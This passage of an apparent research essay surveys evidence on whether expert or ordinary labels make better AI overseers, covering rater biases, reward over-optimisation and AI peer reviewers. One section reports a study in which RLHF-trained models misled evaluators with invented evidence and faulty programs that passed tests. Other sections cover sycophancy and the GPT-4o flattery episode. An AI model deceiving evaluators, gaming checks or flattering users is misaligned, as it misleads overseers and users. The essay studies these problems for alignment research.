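### When the student fails to improve

A teacher may rely on a clue that works only for the examples it learned from. For instance, someone who has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may tell them apart by the background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), the teacher learns from images, some with unusual backgrounds, and then labels new images for the student. The theory predicts that the student will outperform the teacher, given enough labels, if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both sets of images. If they aren't, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels.

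Tests on four image datasets broadly agreed with the theory. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced images, giving the student a more balanced set reduced the student's gain, perhaps because the balanced set contained more of the images that the teacher got wrong. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Annotators could cause the same problem. Code reviewers who trained on web applications may rely on warning signs that mean little in medical device code, and collecting more of their labels on such code wouldn't help.

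Too many labels can even do harm if they all come from one consistent teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student and teacher of the same type and capacity. In some conditions the student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because with too few it learns too little and with too many it can reproduce the teacher exactly, errors included. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing in language models, where adding examples labelled by the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

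Random human mistakes are different, because the same comparison can get a different label next time and more labels always help. A single annotator with fixed habits, whether a person or an AI judge, is closer to the teacher in these experiments. Spreading the work over several people with different habits would cancel some of the errors those habits cause.

### Removing the wrong labels

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, measured how much a teacher model's mistakes lowered its students' accuracy and how much of that loss a developer could recover. Small teacher models answered multiple-choice questions, and larger student models trained on the answers. The researchers also used separate questions with known answers to train a filter that predicted from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer was right. The filter kept only the answers it rated most likely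 to be right. The table shows four of the eight students. The teacher was right 43.1 percent of the time for the OLMo2 students and 52.6 percent for the Qwen3 students.

| Student | Before training | Teacher's answers, chosen at random | Trusted answers only | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
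| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

All four students were better than their teachers before any training, so outperforming the teacher means little here. A more useful measure is the students' improvement from training on the teacher's answers, as a percentage of their improvement from training on correct answers. Over all eight students, unfiltered answers gave 12 to 91 percent of that improvement, and trusted answers gave 93 to 114 percent. The number of training examples was the same in each case, so the gain came from better labels.

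Keeping only the questions on which two teachers agreed worked less well than the filter. For OLMo2-13B, it gave 39 percent of the improvement, compared with 96 percent for the filter. Two weak teachers can agree on a wrong answer, just as the members of a panel can. The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format but did worse on a different kind of task. It also can't be used with human teachers, because it needs a teacher whose internal activity a developer can read. A developer could still train a similar filter on the text of the comparisons, using a sample that experts have checked.

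### Choosing whose labels to use

Typical annotators are a good source of training labels when their mistakes are mostly slips or depend on things the overseer can't see. Experts are worth paying for when typical annotators get a recognisable kind of item wrong about half the time or more. In one extreme case, the SummEval crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'.

Few labeling jobs need experts to check every item. Suppose a company has contractors compare 20,000 pairs of code changes, then has security engineers recheck a random 1,000. The engineers overturn 12 percent of the contractors' choices overall, but 65 percent where one of the changes contains a subtle security hole. If the engineers are right, the company can keep the contractors' labels on most pairs and send the pairs that involve security to the engineers. Measuring how often the contractors agreed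 with each other would not have revealed the problem, because contractors who miss the same holes still agree.

How good the finished overseer has to be is a separate question. A reward model trained by contractors who are right 70 percent of the time might reach 92 percent, which is better than an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. That may be accurate enough for ranking chatbot replies but not for approving code that runs a hospital's equipment. If mistakes would be easy to undo, the company could also train on the engineers' labels and accept an overseer that only matches a typical reviewer.

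The contractors' labels are also a poor test of whether the overseer meets either standard. An overseer that has learned the contractors' shared mistakes can agree with their labels more often than a flawless one does, as the exact copy of Ann did in the earlier example. So a company that trains on cheap labels still needs some trusted labels to measure how good the overseer is.

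## Which human errors an AI overseer inherits

Ordinary raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, sound confident, run long or use familiar wording. These features are all visible to an AI overseer, unlike the handwriting in the earlier essay example, so it can learn the same preferences. Hiring experts would help only if their preferences for these features are weaker, and apparently only the preference for confidence has been compared between crowd workers and more careful raters.

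### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the human raters' choices from those features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

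In a second experiment, crowd workers saw replies to users who held one of 266 common misconceptions. They chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive one that agreed with the user's mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were judging replies to someone else's mistake, and they couldn't look anything up. So raters who aren't being flattered themselves can still reward false agreement because they don't know it is false. Experts should be better at recognising falsehoods in their own field, but there is no obvious reason why expertise would stop them from liking people who agree with them.

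Sharma and colleagues tested no experts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of about 63 percent for how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers. With that much disagreement, the researchers may have been less swayed than the crowd workers by answers that agree with the user, but nobody seems to have checked. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) doesn't evaluate how people perceive it, so it is unclear how often raters notice the flattery they reward.

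The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human choices, and it had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive false answer above a correction with an explanation 45 percent of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time.

Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. They found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent in models trained only to predict text, but present in every version with further training. Further training usually begins with imitating example answers, so human preferences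 needn't be the cause in every case.

### A confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

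| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers missed many errors and ranked the answers' accuracy backwards. A reward model trained on their verdicts would learn that authoritative answers are the most accurate, when they were probably the least accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

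This is the closest thing to a comparison between experts and ordinary raters on any of the four preferences, but the "experts" were language-model researchers who knew what they were testing, not specialists in the subjects of the answers, such as how to make sloe gin. Crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia but earned only 60 pence per pair. Much of the gap may therefore come from the time and care each group took. If so, a developer could reduce the bias by paying ordinary annotators to check facts properly.

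Crowd workers also tended to give higher overall quality scores to answers that a separate group found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this may be deserved, since an answer can sound confident because it is good. But Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that such training raises confidence more than quality, because the models also differed in other ways.

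### Length and familiar wording

In the same study, raters gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. Preferring a longer answer is a mistake only if the extra text adds nothing, and these scores don't show how often that happened. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference partly to ChatGPT's wordiness.

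The psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study worried about giving clients too much detail, which hints that some experts are warier of long answers than ordinary raters are. But nobody seems to have measured how much length sways experts and ordinary raters on the same answers.

The preference for familiar wording is harder to notice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct and used a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to calculate how likely each answer's wording was. They then fitted the ratings to this formula:

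reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

A positive α means raters favour predictable text. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. They link this preference to psychological research showing that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable, so part of α may reflect good judgement rather than bias. No one seems to have measured whether experts have a smaller α either. They might, because specialists have less trouble with unusual phrasing, but they also have their own familiar conventions.

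### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a rater's emotional state and attention could also produce systematic errors. A rater who has spent weeks reading distressing conversations might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that tell the person where to get help. Raters working for the same contractor under the same conditions might develop the same bias, so they would still agree with each other.

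The paper proposes an audit and does not measure any of this in people who rate AI answers. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the figures for how strain affects training are illustrative. For example, if 20 percent of labels came from strained raters and the strain moved their choices by 15 points, preferences over the whole dataset would move by 3 points.

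Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot that would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts, but it would test only whether their measures of comforting language work. To learn whether strain changes raters' preferences, researchers would need experiments with raters, or records of what each rater had read and when. Expertise might not protect raters, since a psychologist who has read distressing conversations all day may be affected too.

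### How a small bias grows

Even a preference of 3 or 6 percentage points can have a much larger effect under optimisation pressure, when a developer trains a model, or selects its outputs, to score well with an overseer.

Suppose an overseer scores each answer by its quality plus half of a style feature, such as how confident it sounds. Quality and style are independent, and both vary in the usual bell-shaped way with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

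1. The scores have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.118.
2. The best of 16 can be expected to lie 1.766 standard deviations above average, which is a lead of 1.97 points.
3. Quality rises by its covariance with the score, divided by the variance of the score, times that lead. This is 1/1.25 × 1.97, or 1.58.
4. By the same calculation, style rises by 0.5/1.25 × 1.97, or 0.79.

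| Answers to choose from | Rise in quality | Rise in style | Rise in quality with an unbiased overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

The developer gets most of the available quality, along with answers that sound much more confident than the model's usual ones. Choosing from more answers increases both. The same bias does more damage when the answers are of similar quality. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.25, choosing the best of 16 raises style by 1.58 of its standard deviations and quality by only 0.79 of its own. A very capable model's answers may often be this similar in quality, because most of them are good.

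Reinforcement learning can have an even stronger effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a smaller penalty means more pressure. Under the ideal solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, a bias worth Δr reward points multiplies the odds that the trained model gives the favoured answer by

exp(Δr / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Take two equally good answers that the original model gives equally often. The table shows how often the trained model would give the one that annotators slightly prefer.

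| Penalty λ | Annotators prefer it 53% of the time | Annotators prefer it 56% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 92% |

The model reproduces the annotators' split when the penalty is 1 and exaggerates it when the penalty is smaller. A 6-point preference, like the largest that Sharma and colleagues found, could then become almost constant. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, and the right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards.

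Typicality bias grows in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues show that when several answers are equally good, the ideal trained model gives each with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + α/λ. Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If α/λ is 1, training changes these to about 66, 24 and 11 percent. If it is 4, the model tells the first joke 92 percent of the time. Their estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average probability per word or part of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

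This narrowing of a model's output, called mode collapse, doesn't always happen. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models produce output that is more varied than the text they are meant to match. The stage of training that reduces variety most also differs between model families, so raters' taste for familiar text can't be the whole explanation.

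### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In the best-of-16 example, quality keeps rising, though more slowly than it could. It can also start to fall, for example when answers become long enough to repeat themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022 by having a large reward model play the part of the human raters and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. They fitted these curves to the large model's score:

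best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original ones. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and α is unrelated to typicality bias. For best-of-n selection, the score peaks at d = α/(2β).

In those experiments the large model's preferences were correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from the smaller model's failure to learn them. Newer work also considers flaws in the human preferences themselves. Zhang and colleagues show that raters' typicality bias can make a model's answers less varied even if the reward model predicts their preferences perfectly.

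Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). To a first approximation, the model agrees more with the user's stated belief after optimisation if the original model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and every set-up they tried changed the model's behaviour.

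In the best-of-16 example, the effect of the overseer's bias depends on whether confident answers are better or worse on average. If they tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between style and quality, the overseer's bonus for style would exactly offset their lower quality. The covariance between style and score would be zero, and selection wouldn't make the answers more confident. This may help explain why, in Sharma and colleagues' study, selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common, although reinforcement learning made some more common. A biased overseer can therefore improve a model's behaviour if its bias is weaker than its preference for good answers.

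### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The errors so far concern features that raters like. Training on human approval might also teach a model to hide its mistakes, which would be more worrying. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

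The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of its program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

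| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The programming model produced faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the original models', so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

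However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they repeated one of the experiments with the problems fixed, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original figures still show that these models' answers can fool experienced evaluators, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

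Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Better programmers might have caught more of the faulty programs, or they might have needed more than ten minutes. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so people with enough time could apparently find the right answer, at least in that task.

### The GPT-4o release

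*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. According to OpenAI's account, published that May, users who tried the update before its full release had responded well, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response. The update had also made users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the training reward, along with several other changes.

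In this real case, a few experts noticed a problem that approval from many more users had concealed. A developer that gave the expert testers a veto would have avoided the release.

But one episode can't show how reliable such testers are. They felt that something was off, and the case is well known because they turned out to be right. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers have had similar doubts about models that caused no trouble. A rule that let any expert's unease stop a release might block many good models.

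Many users complained about the flattery once the update was out, so the episode doesn't show that ordinary people can't recognise it. The problem may have been that OpenAI asked users whether they liked the replies, not whether the replies were honest. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the flattery to user ratings alone. The experts were testing a finished chatbot, so the case doesn't prove that a reward model trained on their preferences would have prevented the problem.

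### What developers can do

Expert labels should help most where ordinary raters make mistakes because they lack the knowledge or time to check. Experts may be no less swayed by tone, length or agreement with the user, so a developer would first have to test this. The developer could write pairs of answers that differ in only one of these features and compare how often each group prefers one version. A few hundred such pairs would be much cheaper than relabelling a whole dataset.

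Written rubrics help only to a limited extent. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who checked a list of errors before giving an overall score paid more attention to those errors, but the crowd workers who judged confident answers more accurate were also using such a list. Raters also let their general impression affect individual criteria. When shown an answer to a different question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it, although neither depends on the question. A rubric is therefore more useful if each criterion is something the rater or overseer can check, such as whether a quoted figure appears in the source.

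A developer can also correct the score directly. In the best-of-16 example, subtracting half of the style feature would remove the bias and raise the gain in quality from 1.58 to 1.77. But a developer who overestimated the bias and subtracted the whole feature would create an equal bias in the opposite direction. Length is especially hard to correct for because a long answer is sometimes better, so the correction needs trusted labels to separate useful detail from padding.

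Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that corrections for a single bias, most often length, usually work poorly outside the narrow settings they were designed for. Their alternative builds each score from a small number of learned factors and discourages the reward model from relying on incidental ones. They report that it substantially reduces over-optimisation. But like the programs that search for wrong labels, their method is unlikely to recognise a bias that every rater shares.

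Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing in training. Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler method of putting a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the reward model scores. The reward model's choices became less sycophantic, but were still much worse than a perfect judge's. When the ordinary reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to agree with the user, the answers it picked endorsed about 75 percent of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25 percent.

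Developers can also leave the overseer as it is and change how they use the trained model. Zhang and colleagues prompt a model for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, without making it less accurate or safe in their tests. This method restores variety that training had suppressed, but the overseer would still rate familiar answers higher when developers used it to train another model.

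## Whether AI judges already outperform the best people

Whether a developer can use an AI judge depends on the choice between the typical and best human standards only if the judge performs somewhere between them. A judge that outperforms the best people available meets both standards, and one that does worse than ordinary people fails both.

The automated graders for GDPval and HealthBench come close to ordinary experts, but neither comparison included the very best experts. In a harder test, researchers compared AI peer reviews of scientific papers with the best human reviews they could find, and the AI reviews did well. However, AI marks for undergraduate essays often differ from lecturers' marks.

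### Referees at Nature journals

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and the human referees' published reports. They gave three AI models the versions of the papers that the referees had seen. The models could read supplementary files, run code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data. Each model wrote up to five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

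Kim and colleagues then split the human reports into single criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating all 2,960 criticisms, human and AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, how significant it was, and whether it came with enough evidence. A criticism with the top rating on all three counted as fully positive. The scientists also picked the best and worst human report on each paper.

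| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a larger share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated referee, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 20 points). Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from that referee, and all three models were well ahead of the lowest-rated referee.

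However, between 14 and 18 percent of the models' criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8 percent of the top-rated referee's. A journal that cared mainly about accuracy would place all three models between the worst and best referees, so it could use them under a lenient standard but not under the best human standard.

The fully positive share also favours short reviews. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models on this measure, because a reviewer with only five points can leave out the minor ones, even though Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter test for the models. The referees had no limit and often included small corrections. In total, the scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to the top-rated referees' criticisms and 259 to GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have received about twice as many useful points from the top-rated referee, although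 GPT-5.2 might have supplied more without the limit.

The scientists' opinions of whole reviews avoid this problem. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated referee's in 48.6 percent of assessments, Claude's in 32.1 percent and Gemini's in 30.3 percent. Ties count in the models' favour, so GPT-5.2 was probably close to the top-rated referee but slightly behind.

That is still impressive, because choosing the top-rated referee after reading the reports makes the standard harder to meet, as with the top scorer in the earlier example. But the best of a paper's two or three referees may not be among the best reviewers in the field.

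The ratings are uncertain. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 85.8 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, because both called most criticisms correct and they often disagreed about which ones were wrong. Kim and colleagues prefer a different correction for chance, which gives 0.82. When the scientists rated a criticism's significance on a three-level scale, they agreed 59.9 percent of the time.

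### What the AI reviewers got wrong and what they added

Kim and colleagues used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the models that the human referees didn't share. Three caused most of the incorrect criticisms. The models had a limited grasp of the methods normal in a particular subfield, they lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and they treated minor issues as serious.

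How much harm the models' errors do depends on who reads the review. A specialist may need years to learn which shortcuts a subfield accepts and why. An author without that experience, such as a doctoral student, could waste weeks on a confident criticism of an acceptable method. Editors have more experience but often work outside the paper's subfield.

Twenty-six percent of the models' criticisms were ones that no referee had raised. The scientists considered 81.8 percent of these correct, but these criticisms were less likely to be highly significant than those a referee had also made.

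Adding one AI reviewer to a group of referees seems to do little harm to the variety of criticism. One AI reviewer made 27.1 percent of the points that a given referee made, close to the 25.8 percent that another referee made. Replacing every referee with AI would reduce variety more. Three AI reviewers together made only 46.3 percent of the referees' criticisms, although they commented on the parts of the paper behind 83.0 percent of them. The AI reviewers also repeated each other more than referees did. About 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point, compared with about 3 percent of pairs from two referees.

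Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement referees, not replace them. Their results support this for a whole panel of referees, but less clearly for a single referee, since all three models wrote better criticisms on average than the lowest-rated referee did.

### How consistent referees are

Some researchers test AI reviewers by whether they predict a journal's or conference's decisions. This is a weak test because those decisions depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, as Kim and colleagues recount.

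If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on 75 percent of decisions. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would have agreed on 62.5 percent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.33. An AI reviewer could reproduce one committee's decisions exactly and still reject half of the papers the other accepted.

The typical standard is easy to meet when people are this inconsistent, and meeting it may not be worth much. Wilder, who has overseen the reviewing of a group of papers as an area chair at NeurIPS, writes in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that most reviews don't help much in deciding whether to accept a paper, although a smaller number are far more useful. An AI reviewer that only equalled a typical referee would add another of the less helpful reviews.

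A more detailed comparison uses ratings from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had six AI models rate 57 of these papers using the experts' guidelines. On overall quality, the best model, GPT-5 Pro, agreed with an expert's ranking of the papers at least as well as two experts agreed with each other. By this measure, GPT-5 Pro meets the standard of a typical paid expert.

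However, the models gave most papers similar ratings, which doesn't lower their score when only rankings are compared. Suppose an expert rates three papers 40, 60 and 90 out of 100, and a model rates them 62, 65 and 70. The rankings match perfectly, but a funder that supports papers rated above 80 would choose one paper using the expert's ratings and none using the model's. The models also varied in how many of the experts' concerns they identified. Klotzbücher and colleagues recommend using top models as additional raters. They think their results understate what AI can do, because each model received only one prompt and couldn't search for information or revise its work.

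### Claude and well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington set the human standard higher by using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid and can expect more work if they do a good job. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

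The study covers 134 of these reviews, written about 124 manuscripts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a prompt written for it and web access. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

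EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, Claude won 132 of 134 comparisons and the human reviewers won none. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. It ranked Claude's review higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, both overall and on each of seven aspects, such as methods and communication.

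Three former editors of leading journals each judged the same ten of the pairs and chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgements. Because the pairs were the same, this is weaker evidence than 30 separate comparisons would be. The editors chose the human review only four times, so Claude must have won at least eight of the ten pairs by majority vote. If the two kinds of review were equally good, Claude would win eight or more about 5 percent of the time.

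This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI reviewer can meet the best human standard. King and Worthington chose the human reviews by the quality of the service that produced them, not by how well each review turned out, which would have favored lucky ones. They disclose a conflict of interest because they created and run rapidPeer, which pays human reviewers, but a finding that AI reviews better is unlikely to promote that service.

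### An AI judge of AI reviews

An AI judge might prefer Claude's reviews because they read like AI writing. To check for this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company and rewrote the human reviews in Claude's style. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude kept its advantage after the rewrite, and also among reviews of similar length.

These checks rule out the simplest explanations, but rewriting a review changes only its wording. GPT-5.5 and Claude might also favor the same kind of content, perhaps a long list of specific, polite suggestions that covers every part of the paper. A human reviewer who spent two pages on one fatal flaw would then lose, even if that flaw mattered more than everything in Claude's review. AI judges from different companies tend to agree with each other more than with people, as Mao found with astronomy questions.

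GPT-5.5 chose Claude over the human reviewers all 132 times. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds a win this large suspicious. Human reviewers vary in skill, so one would expect the best of them to win now and then, and the editors did choose a human review in 13 percent of their judgements. If GPT-5.5 had shared the editors' preferences, it would have been extremely unlikely to choose Claude every time. Both preferred AI reviews, but GPT-5.5 probably favours them more than the editors do.

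Erz raises several other objections. The AI judge compared the reviews on aspects that an AI had generated, and nobody checked these against aspects that people had proposed. Few of the manuscripts were qualitative. The editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and they hadn't read the manuscripts. Even so, Erz considers language models excellent reviewers and has used them on draft papers for years.

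GPT-5.5 made its overall choices without the manuscripts too. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when King and Worthington later gave the model the full text, it still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. So the result doesn't depend on the judge lacking the manuscripts. But an AI judge with the manuscript may still miss mistakes that only a specialist would recognise.

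### Two ways to count errors

King and Worthington also checked individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. They counted 5.5 percent of assessments of Claude's claims as incorrect (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9 percent for the human reviewers (152 of 956). Kim and colleagues, however, found that the AI models were wrong more often than the top-rated referees.

Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model than the ones in Kim and colleagues' study, which could explain part of the difference. The definition of an error probably matters more. King and Worthington's check counted a claim as an error if the manuscript contained evidence against it, but not if the claim couldn't be verified. A person who reads quickly and overlooks a table will make many such errors, while an AI model that can search the whole text should make few.

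A reviewer might complain that a study used only 12 mice, when 12 is normal and sufficient for that type of experiment. The claim would pass King and Worthington's check because the manuscript confirms that there were 12 mice, but a scientist in Kim and colleagues' study who knew the subfield would mark the criticism as incorrect. AI reviewers may therefore make fewer factual mistakes about a paper than the best people do, but misjudge its methods more often.

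Two other comparisons that King and Worthington cite also had opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

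These results can both be right, because one study examined what the reviews discussed and the other asked editors how good the reviews were. Kim and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.2's criticisms got high ratings but that the AI models repeated one another. The two journal studies also used different models and instructions, so the variety of points may not fully explain why their results differ.

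A good review can also miss the most serious problem in a paper. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite Zhang and Abernethy (2025), who report that even the strongest reasoning models found only a small fraction of confirmed critical errors in manuscripts. This doesn't show that people would have found more, because human referees often miss major errors too. Neither editors' preferences nor the share of correct criticisms would show how many serious errors a reviewer missed. Researchers could measure this by giving AI models and well-paid reviewers the same papers with known errors and counting how many each group finds.

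### Marking undergraduate essays

AI judges look much less capable in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a study of essay marking at three British universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays that students had written for real assessments. The researchers combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models, and compared the result with the official marks.

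| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks (out of 100) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

A degree class is a broad grade, such as a First (70 or more) or an Upper Second (60 to 69). The AI mark fell in the same class as the official mark for 44 percent of all 761 essays, or for half if each university counts equally. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because the researchers chose the best of 27 prompts for each model by testing them on a sample of the same essays.

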